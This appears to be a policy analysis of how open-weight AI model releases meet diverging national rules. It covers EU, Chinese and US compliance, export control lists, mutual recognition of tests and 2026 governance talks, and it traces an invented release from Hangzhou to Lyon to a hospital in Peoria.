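Some rules differ without conflicting, so a developer can comply with all of them. From January 2027, a large developer will have 72 hours to tell New York about a critical safety incident and 15 days to tell California. It can meet both deadlines by sending both states one report within 72 hours. Complying mostly takes staff time, which is a greater burden for smaller companies. In *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law student Aryan Sharma argues that large firms can pay for a compliance team in each jurisdiction, while mid-sized ones have to stay out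 of some markets or risk penalties.

Other rules require much the same thing in different forms. Since September 2025 China has required a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The EU's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, require a machine-readable mark, and South Korea has its own labelling duty. One picture can carry all of these, but somebody has to write and test the code for each. Sharma calls the Chinese and Korean rules distinct paradigms rather than extra layers over the EU's. That seems right for China's control of what a chatbot may say, but too strong for labels. A provider that publishes only weights largely avoids the labelling work, because the software around the model adds the labels.

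A strict conflict, in which obeying one law means breaking another, is rarer. The most likely case for an open model is a European Commission demand, enforceable by a fine, for test records held in China. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authority. Because the law allows transfers with approval, the conflict is strict only if the authority refuses or has not answered by the Commission's deadline. A strict conflict is more likely under China's secrecy law, since officials are unlikely to approve the release of anything they class as a state secret.

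In 2024 the European Commission searched the Warsaw and Rotterdam offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' emails stored in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over would break Chinese law. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, and the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in 2025. The judges were not convinced that Chinese law made compliance impossible. An AI developer making the same argument should therefore expect to prove that it asked for approval to export the data and did not get it. It could also lower the risk by giving its test records to a representative in Europe before anyone demands them. Since 2024, China has let companies send much ordinary business data abroad without a review if it includes no personal or "important" data.

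Sanctions create the clearest strict conflicts. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Deutsche Telekom, which earns about half its revenue in the United States, cut off an Iranian bank's phone lines, and the bank sued. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the EU ban applied even though no American official had ordered the cut-off, but it told the German judges to weigh the losses the company might suffer. A similar Chinese law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies and lets those companies sue. If Washington sanctioned Moonshot, as it threatened to do in July, a cloud company with business in both countries could not obey both the American sanctions and the Chinese law.

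### What a single provider can do

The simplest strategy is to meet the strictest rule everywhere. This works when rules differ only in degree, as reporting deadlines do. It fails when one country requires what another forbids, and it lets a single government that refuses to permit a release block it worldwide. Once model weights are public, users can also train out any refusals that the most cautious country required, so the strategy covers only what the provider does before release.

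A provider can also release a model in stages, offering it through an API while it collects approvals and then posting the weights. It could use a period like the twelve days of API access before Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The provider needs all the approvals before anyone can download the weights, because people in the first country can send them to everybody else. Companies that run their own models can instead launch country by country. Google opened its Bard chatbot in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, where the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information.

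Regional versions suit a hosted service because the company can filter answers differently for each country. When the weights are published, users can choose any version or make their own. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A separate European edition doesn't reduce the provider's duties under the EU's AI Act either, because people in the EU could also download the other edition, which brings that edition under the Act.

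A developer can end a strict conflict by excluding a territory, so that the territory's law no longer applies. If the Beijing developer really kept its model out of the EU, the Commission would have little reason to demand its test records. On a public download page, though, the exclusion is mostly a licence term. Somebody can upload a copy elsewhere, and a clinic in Lisbon can then run the model without the documents the EU wanted. The laws of the developer's and host's own countries still apply despite the exclusion.

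Some developers avoid a country's rules by working somewhere else. In the 1990s the OpenBSD operating system project wrote its encryption code outside the United States so that American export rules would not apply. RISC-V, a foundation that maintains an open chip design, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 after members worried about trade restrictions. Both moves worked because the projects did the work, or published it openly, beyond the reach of those rules. Moving a finished private model is harder because the move may count as an export. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to a takeover by Meta, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with its technology export rules. Moving would also do little to avoid the EU's or California's AI laws, since neither depends on where the developer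 is.

### A shared control list

Governments can spare providers some of this work by agreeing on what to control. The main model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members control exports of weapons and dual-use technology such as encryption. Members agree on common lists, but each writes the lists into its own law and decides which permits to grant. They tell each other about some of the exports they have refused. A member may still approve a sale that another has refused, but if the item is on the dual-use list, it should report the sale to the others.

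The lists do not cover software or technology in the public domain, which the Arrangement defines as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The American exclusion for published material uses nearly the same words, and the EU's control list has the same exception. If members added model weights to the list, published weights would stay outside it unless they also rewrote the exception.

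Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists need consensus, and Russia is a member. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked new controls that most other members wanted, so those members have started to coordinate controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment that it had agreed with a smaller group of governments, and it eased the permit rules for countries with equivalent controls. A year later the EU added several similar items to its own list. This approach is faster than consensus, but it binds only governments that already agree.

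For open models, the larger problem is that China is not a member, so a shared list would miss the developers of the strongest open-weight models. Agreeing on a compute threshold for the list might be easy, since China's draft and the withdrawn American rule both use 10^26 FLOP. Agreeing on how to control publication would be hard, because both governments exempt technology that is already public and neither has tried to make the other's approval a condition of release.

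### Common forms and recognised tests

Common forms address differences in the form of national duties. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, recommend "crosswalks", tables that match equivalent requirements across American, international and European technical standards. A crosswalk for the one-page attestation form would show which line meets which law's requirements, but it would not require any authority to accept a test result.

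Countries can keep different rules and still use mutual recognition, an agreement that a check done in one country counts in another. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, approved American laboratories can certify that telecoms equipment meets European rules, and European laboratories can do the same for the American market.

Countries limit how far they trust each other's testing when security is at stake. About 30 countries recognise each other's certificates for secure computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but since 2014 they have normally done so only up to the second of seven levels of scrutiny. AI tests for weapons knowledge would be closer to the top of that scale.

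Scher and Thiergart name three things a country would need before it could rely on another's evaluation: certainty that the testers had the right model, a process that exposes neither side's secrets, and tests that measure the danger. The first two are much easier for open-weight models, which any government can identify by hash and test after release. Recognising another country's evaluation therefore matters mainly in the weeks before release, when only the provider's home authority may have the weights. Where the technical tools are not ready, Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often replace them, and interviews and whistleblower programmes would also help.

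A recognised test may also miss problems that arise where people use the model. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN scientific panel found that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Results from a laboratory in Beijing or London would be of little use to the patient in Luanda unless somebody had tested the model in the language the patient uses.

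Sharma suggests copying the EU's privacy law, which lets the Commission declare that another country protects personal data adequately. Companies may then send data there without extra safeguards. The EU's top court has struck down two such decisions about the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and companies had to rearrange their transfers each time. A regulator that withdrew its recognition of a foreign AI test would have a worse problem, because the models it had let through would stay in circulation. Recognising a named test, run by a named body on one version of a model, would be safer.

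The United States currently has little that other jurisdictions could recognise. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government see leading models up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order does not mention testing. The federal centre at NIST that tests models has separate agreements with five companies, and it isn't clear whether the two arrangements will be connected.

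### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stronger scheme, in which an international organisation would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet a common standard and certify the country rather than its companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. This would give governments that want to trade a reason to regulate their own developers.

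Aviation has a similar system. The American regulator rates how well other countries supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. Evidence on how strong such incentives are comes from money laundering, where an international task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Most of that drop happens because banks avoid listed countries.

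An open model is harder to keep out than an airline, because downloads don't pass through customs and a product's maker may not know or admit which model the product uses. Limits on chips would be easier to enforce but would not affect models already released. If China stayed out of the scheme, certified countries would have to bar products built on Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones. The clinics' app in Lisbon would be among those products. If China joined, someone would have to inspect how Chinese ministries supervise Chinese companies. Certification might still work among countries that import most of their AI, but it can't restrain the leading developers unless both the United States and China take part.

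### Where the talks stood in late 2026

Finland and Norway put forward the proposal closest to a new supervisory body on 21 September, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission, want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The text does not address open weights. Neither the United States nor China had signed.

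The US government opposes global governance of AI. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in February that the United States "totally" rejects it. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The administration is more open to narrow deals. In June a senior State Department official saw possible benefits in working with allies on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

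After a summit in Washington, the United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), from the Associated Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the dialogue has begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The channel could carry a warning about a dangerous open model within hours, but it does not commit either side to test anything.

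China has meanwhile founded its own body, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed an agreement to create on 16 July. Members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. WAICO's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This is a general aim rather than a duty to test or notify, so it is too early to tell whether WAICO will address model releases.

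| Forum | Participants | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July | All 193 member states | Yes, at working level | Yes |
| WAICO, July | 29 founding members | No | Yes |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September | 22 leaders | No | No |
| Incident channel, September | Two governments | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration, November | 9 governments and 9 companies at signing | No | No |

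The groups partly overlap. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to WAICO, signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and joined an American-led partnership on chip and mineral supplies.

The Paris Declaration goes furthest on open models. Signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating leading models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository, which is the groundwork mutual recognition needs. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers also acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open weights, but they did not promise any particular measure. Their commitment to build shutdown mechanisms covers only operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy. The signatories included Hugging Face, Mistral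 AI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Chinese company.

Two weeks later, at a UN summit in Barbados, French President Emmanuel Macron said 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed, and he wanted acceptance of the principles to become a condition of market access. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted models to be sold only if buyers could cut them off in an emergency. That condition would not cover an open-weight model, which comes without a sale, and a government could switch off its own copy but not an attacker's. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

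### Whether the loosest country decides for everyone

Many people in these talks see differences between national rules as a danger. Oweke argues in *Who is accountable when AI goes global* that the existing patchwork can create and worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinating mechanism could help. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom. The worry with open weights is that if one country allows a release that all the others would refuse, people in those other countries can still download it.

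There are still good reasons for countries to have different rules. Nobody yet knows which rules work, and governments that try different approaches can learn from each other's results. A badly chosen threshold in one country also does less damage than the same mistake in a treaty. Countries also have different priorities. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

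There is also little sign so far that developers choose where to publish by how lenient the rules are, as those who fear a race to the bottom assume. The strongest open models come from China despite its stricter draft export rules, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. This could change if a government began refusing releases instead of recording them.

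Publishing a single file can extend the effect of one jurisdiction's strict rules to others. A provider that wants European customers has to publish a summary of its training data, which anyone in the world can then read. Documentation rules spread this way, but rules on safeguards do so only weakly.

The loosest national rule matters most when a model is released, and only among countries whose companies can train a leading model. Hacker and colleagues distinguish these developer countries from deployer countries, which can do little about how others build models but can still regulate their use at home. A lenient law in Brazil would not reduce the duties of clinics in Lisbon. Governments could therefore agree on tests for the few models that are more capable than any already public, and keep their own rules for hospitals, schools and employers.

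## One release taken through every step

The release in this section and the three organisations that handle it are invented. A company in Hangzhou trains a text model with 2.1 trillion weights, using 6×10^25 FLOP, and publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence on an American download site. A firm in Lyon trains the model further on medical texts, using another 10^25 FLOP, and posts its version on the same site. A hospital in Peoria, Illinois, uses the Lyon version to draft discharge letters.

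The Hangzhou company publishes in February 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are in force. The example assumes that China has adopted its draft export list unchanged by then. If it has not, the company registers the export instead of getting a permit.

### Where the numbers fall

| Test | Line | This release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft, number of weights | 2 trillion | 2.1 trillion | Above |
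| Chinese draft, training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 6×10^25 | Below |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 6×10^25 | Above |
| California and New York | 10^26 FLOP | 6×10^25, or 7×10^25 with Lyon's training | Below |
| EU one-third rule for Lyon | 2×10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | Below |

The compute results are fairly safe. If the Hangzhou figure were 30% too low, the error the EU tolerates, the true total would be 7.8×10^25, still under the American line. The margin is smaller under the one-third rule. If Hangzhou had overstated its compute by 30% and Lyon had understated its own by 30%, Lyon's training would be 1.3×10^25, still under the line of 1.4×10^25.

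Anyone can count the weights exactly, but this result is the easiest to change. If the company removed 5% of the weights, the model would have fewer than 2 trillion, and only the ranking test could then put it on the Chinese list.

### The steps and their documents

| Decision | Rule behind it | Document | Who keeps it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the EU before training | Systemic-risk threshold | Notification with the compute estimate | Hangzhou company and European Commission | The Commission, which can demand training records |
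| Appoint an EU representative | AI Act, since the open-source exemption does not apply | Signed mandate | Representative | The Commission |
| Test the model and reduce its risks | AI Act | Safety report and one-page form | Company, with copies at the representative | The Commission; anyone can repeat the public tests |
| Give two weeks' notice of release | None yet, only the proposal for a notice | Notice with the file hash | A technical agency | The agency, on release day |
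| Get a Chinese export permit | Draft list, number of weights | Automatic permit | Company and commerce ministry | The ministry |
| Publish without an American permit | Published exclusion | Dated copy of the page and licence | Company | Anyone who opens the page |
| File nothing in California or New York | 10^26 FLOP threshold | Compute calculation | Company | State officials, if they can get the records |
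| Add the licence and a signature | Apache 2.0; signing is voluntary | Licence file and signed manifest | Download site | Anyone |
| Lyon takes on no provider duties | One-third rule | Compute calculation and a new form naming the parent | Lyon firm | The Commission; anyone can run a lineage test |
| Peoria uses the model for letters | Health-privacy law and hospital policy | Inventory entry, local test results and logs | Hospital | Its auditors and health regulators |

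### Hangzhou, before the upload

The company first has to deal with the European Commission, long before it has a model to publish. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, here 6.0×10^25 FLOP, and explain how the company estimated it. If the company does not notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as a systemic risk and fine the company. But someone first has to notice the omission, most likely because the model scores close to the best ones, outsiders estimate that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has no notification for it.

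The company also has to decide whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. If it signs, the Commission will mainly check whether it keeps to the code, and may take that into account when setting a fine. If it doesn't, it has to show by other means that it meets its duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information. Signing would probably be cheaper for a company with few staff in Europe.

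The company should give its representative copies of the test records before release. If it leaves the records in China, the problem would surface only after the weights are public, when the Commission receives a reply that the company is waiting for Chinese approval.

The EU requires a provider to report a serious theft of its model's weights. If thieves copied the Hangzhou company's weights in January, the company would probably have to tell the Commission, even though it planned to publish the same files in February. The report would still be useful, because the thieves would have the model before defenders did.

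In China, the model needs a permit only because of its size. Developers often upload files to a private page before making the page public. The private upload sends unpublished weights to the United States, which the ministry could treat as an ordinary export. The company should therefore have the permit before it uploads anything. If it uploads first, the site's records will show an upload date earlier than the permit's date.

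The automatic permit could also turn into a real review. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). That sounds more like approval than registration, though the wording may be loose. If permits began to take months instead of days, or some companies never got them, officials would be deciding which models could be released.

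### On the American site

Once the page is public, the company needs no American permit. If the hash of the published files does not match the one in the notice, the company published different files from the ones it tested, perhaps because it made a late correction. It then has to repeat the tests.

The company sends nothing to California or New York, and neither state can easily confirm that this is correct. If the model had really reached 10^26 FLOP, the company would have had to leave out at least 40% of its compute. State officials could discover the omission if the company gave different figures to different authorities, or if a cloud company's rental records showed far more chip time than the stated figure requires. If the company trained the model in its own data centre, there would be no rental records to check.

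### Lyon

The Lyon firm uses 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, which would take 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips a little over three months at 40% of their top speed. The one-third threshold is twice that amount of compute, so the firm has none of the AI Act's duties for model providers even though it is in the EU, while the company in Hangzhou has all of them.

This depends on the Lyon firm knowing the 6×10^25 figure. The Hangzhou company must report it to the Commission, but that does not make it available to the Lyon firm. If the Lyon firm could not estimate the figure, the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^24 FLOP would apply. Its training used three times that much compute, so it would take on the full systemic-risk duties. Publishing the compute on the one-page form prevents this.

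The Commission's test counts the compute used "for the modification", which seems to leave open whether two rounds of training count together. If Lyon added 1.5×10^25 FLOP next year, each round would be below the threshold but the total would be 2.5×10^25. A cautious firm would add them up and ask the AI Office.

Lyon also keeps the Apache licence with the files and fills in its own form. The most serious failure here would be to copy Hangzhou's safety scores into that form as if they described the new version. Anyone comparing the two forms would see different file hashes but identical scores, and identical scores are very unlikely after that much training.

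### Peoria

At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.1 terabytes, so the hospital needs at least 27 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. It rents four servers with eight chips each. The cloud company knows that a hospital is renting 32 chips but probably not which model it runs on them.

The AI Act does not apply as long as the hospital uses the model and its output only in the United States. The Illinois law targets large developers, so the hospital's duties come mostly from health-privacy law and its ordinary responsibility for patients. Before a doctor sees a draft letter, staff should check that the files match Lyon's signature, test the model on old cases with known correct letters, and record the installed version's hash.

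Suppose in June a researcher finds that the Hangzhou model sometimes changes drug doses when it summarises long records. The Hangzhou developer has no list of users, and the Lyon developer does not know the hospital exists. The hospital gets the warning only if it follows both developers' fault pages, and it can act on the warning only if its inventory shows the parent model. The records have failed if the hospital first hears about the fault from a newspaper or from a pharmacist who spots a wrong dose.

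### Changing one fact at a time

In each column below, only one fact differs from the original case.

| Duty | American developer | Licence with a cap of 100 million users | Unsigned copy on another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese permit | Disappears | May become an ordinary permit | None for the copy |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stay with Hangzhou, which cannot correct the copy |
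| American permit | Still none | Probably none | None, since the weights are already public |
| State duties for frontier models | Still none | Still none | Still none |
| Lyon's provider duties | Still none | Still none | May appear, if Lyon works from the copy |
| Licence terms | Unchanged | Lyon must pass on the cap | Easily lost and hard to enforce |

If the developer were in Denver, it would not need the Chinese permit, and it would usually avoid the risk that Chinese law blocks access to its test records. It would have no additional state duties, because 6×10^25 FLOP is too little compute to trigger them wherever the developer is based. Its EU duties would stay the same, including the need for a representative. The American government could more easily pressure the company before publication, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but the company would have a stronger free-speech claim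 against a government order.

A user cap in the licence changes nothing in the EU, because a model this large does not qualify for the open-source exemption anyway. In China, however, the automatic permit is for open-source releases, and the ministry might decide that a capped licence is not open source. A public download cannot go through the ordinary permit procedure, so a clause aimed at a few giant competitors could stop the release. The company should ask the ministry before it writes the clause, because the only sign of a later refusal would be that the permit never arrives.

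An unsigned copy causes the most problems for the regime. Suppose somebody downloads the Hangzhou model, deletes the licence and form, and uploads the files elsewhere under a new name. Renaming a copy does not count as developing a model, so apparently no new provider is responsible for it. The Hangzhou provider keeps its duties but has no control over the other site.

The hospital or Lyon can still identify unchanged files in minutes, because their hashes match Hangzhou's signed manifest. If the uploader changed the weights, they need a lineage test instead. If Lyon skipped both checks and trained from the copy, it might not know the original compute, and the substitute line could make it a provider with the heaviest duties. If the hospital used the copy directly, it would not get the test results, the licence or any warning about drug doses.

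### A checklist for judging a regime

These signs measure whether the documents work. The number of filings is a poor measure of that, as the encryption notices showed. A regulator could collect most of these signs from public download pages by sampling a few hundred models a year.

| What should be true | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities hear about the largest models before the public does | Models that outsiders place above 10^25 FLOP, compared with notifications made before release | Any known company missing from the notifications |
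| Permits do not turn into hidden bans | Median and longest wait, and refusals without written reasons | Waits grow from days to months |
| The published file is the tested file | Share of notified releases whose hash matches the test report | Any mismatch without a new test |
| Test results are honest | Share of public scores that an outside laboratory can reproduce | Repeated gaps in the developer's favour |
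| Modifiers pass on a model's origin and compute | Share of modified models that name their parent and its compute | Stays near today's level, with under 30% of models naming a parent |
| Licences travel with the files | Share of permissively licensed models with the full text and copyright notice | Stays near the 3.2% that auditors found in 2026 |
| Warnings reach deployers | Share of known deployers that confirm a harmless test warning within 72 hours | Fewer than half confirm |
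| Honest developers can obey every law at once | Demands they could not meet because another country forbade it | The same conflict recurs without an agreed solution |
| Small publishers can cope | Staff hours per release, and small modifiers who file without having to | Hours rise while the other signs do not improve |
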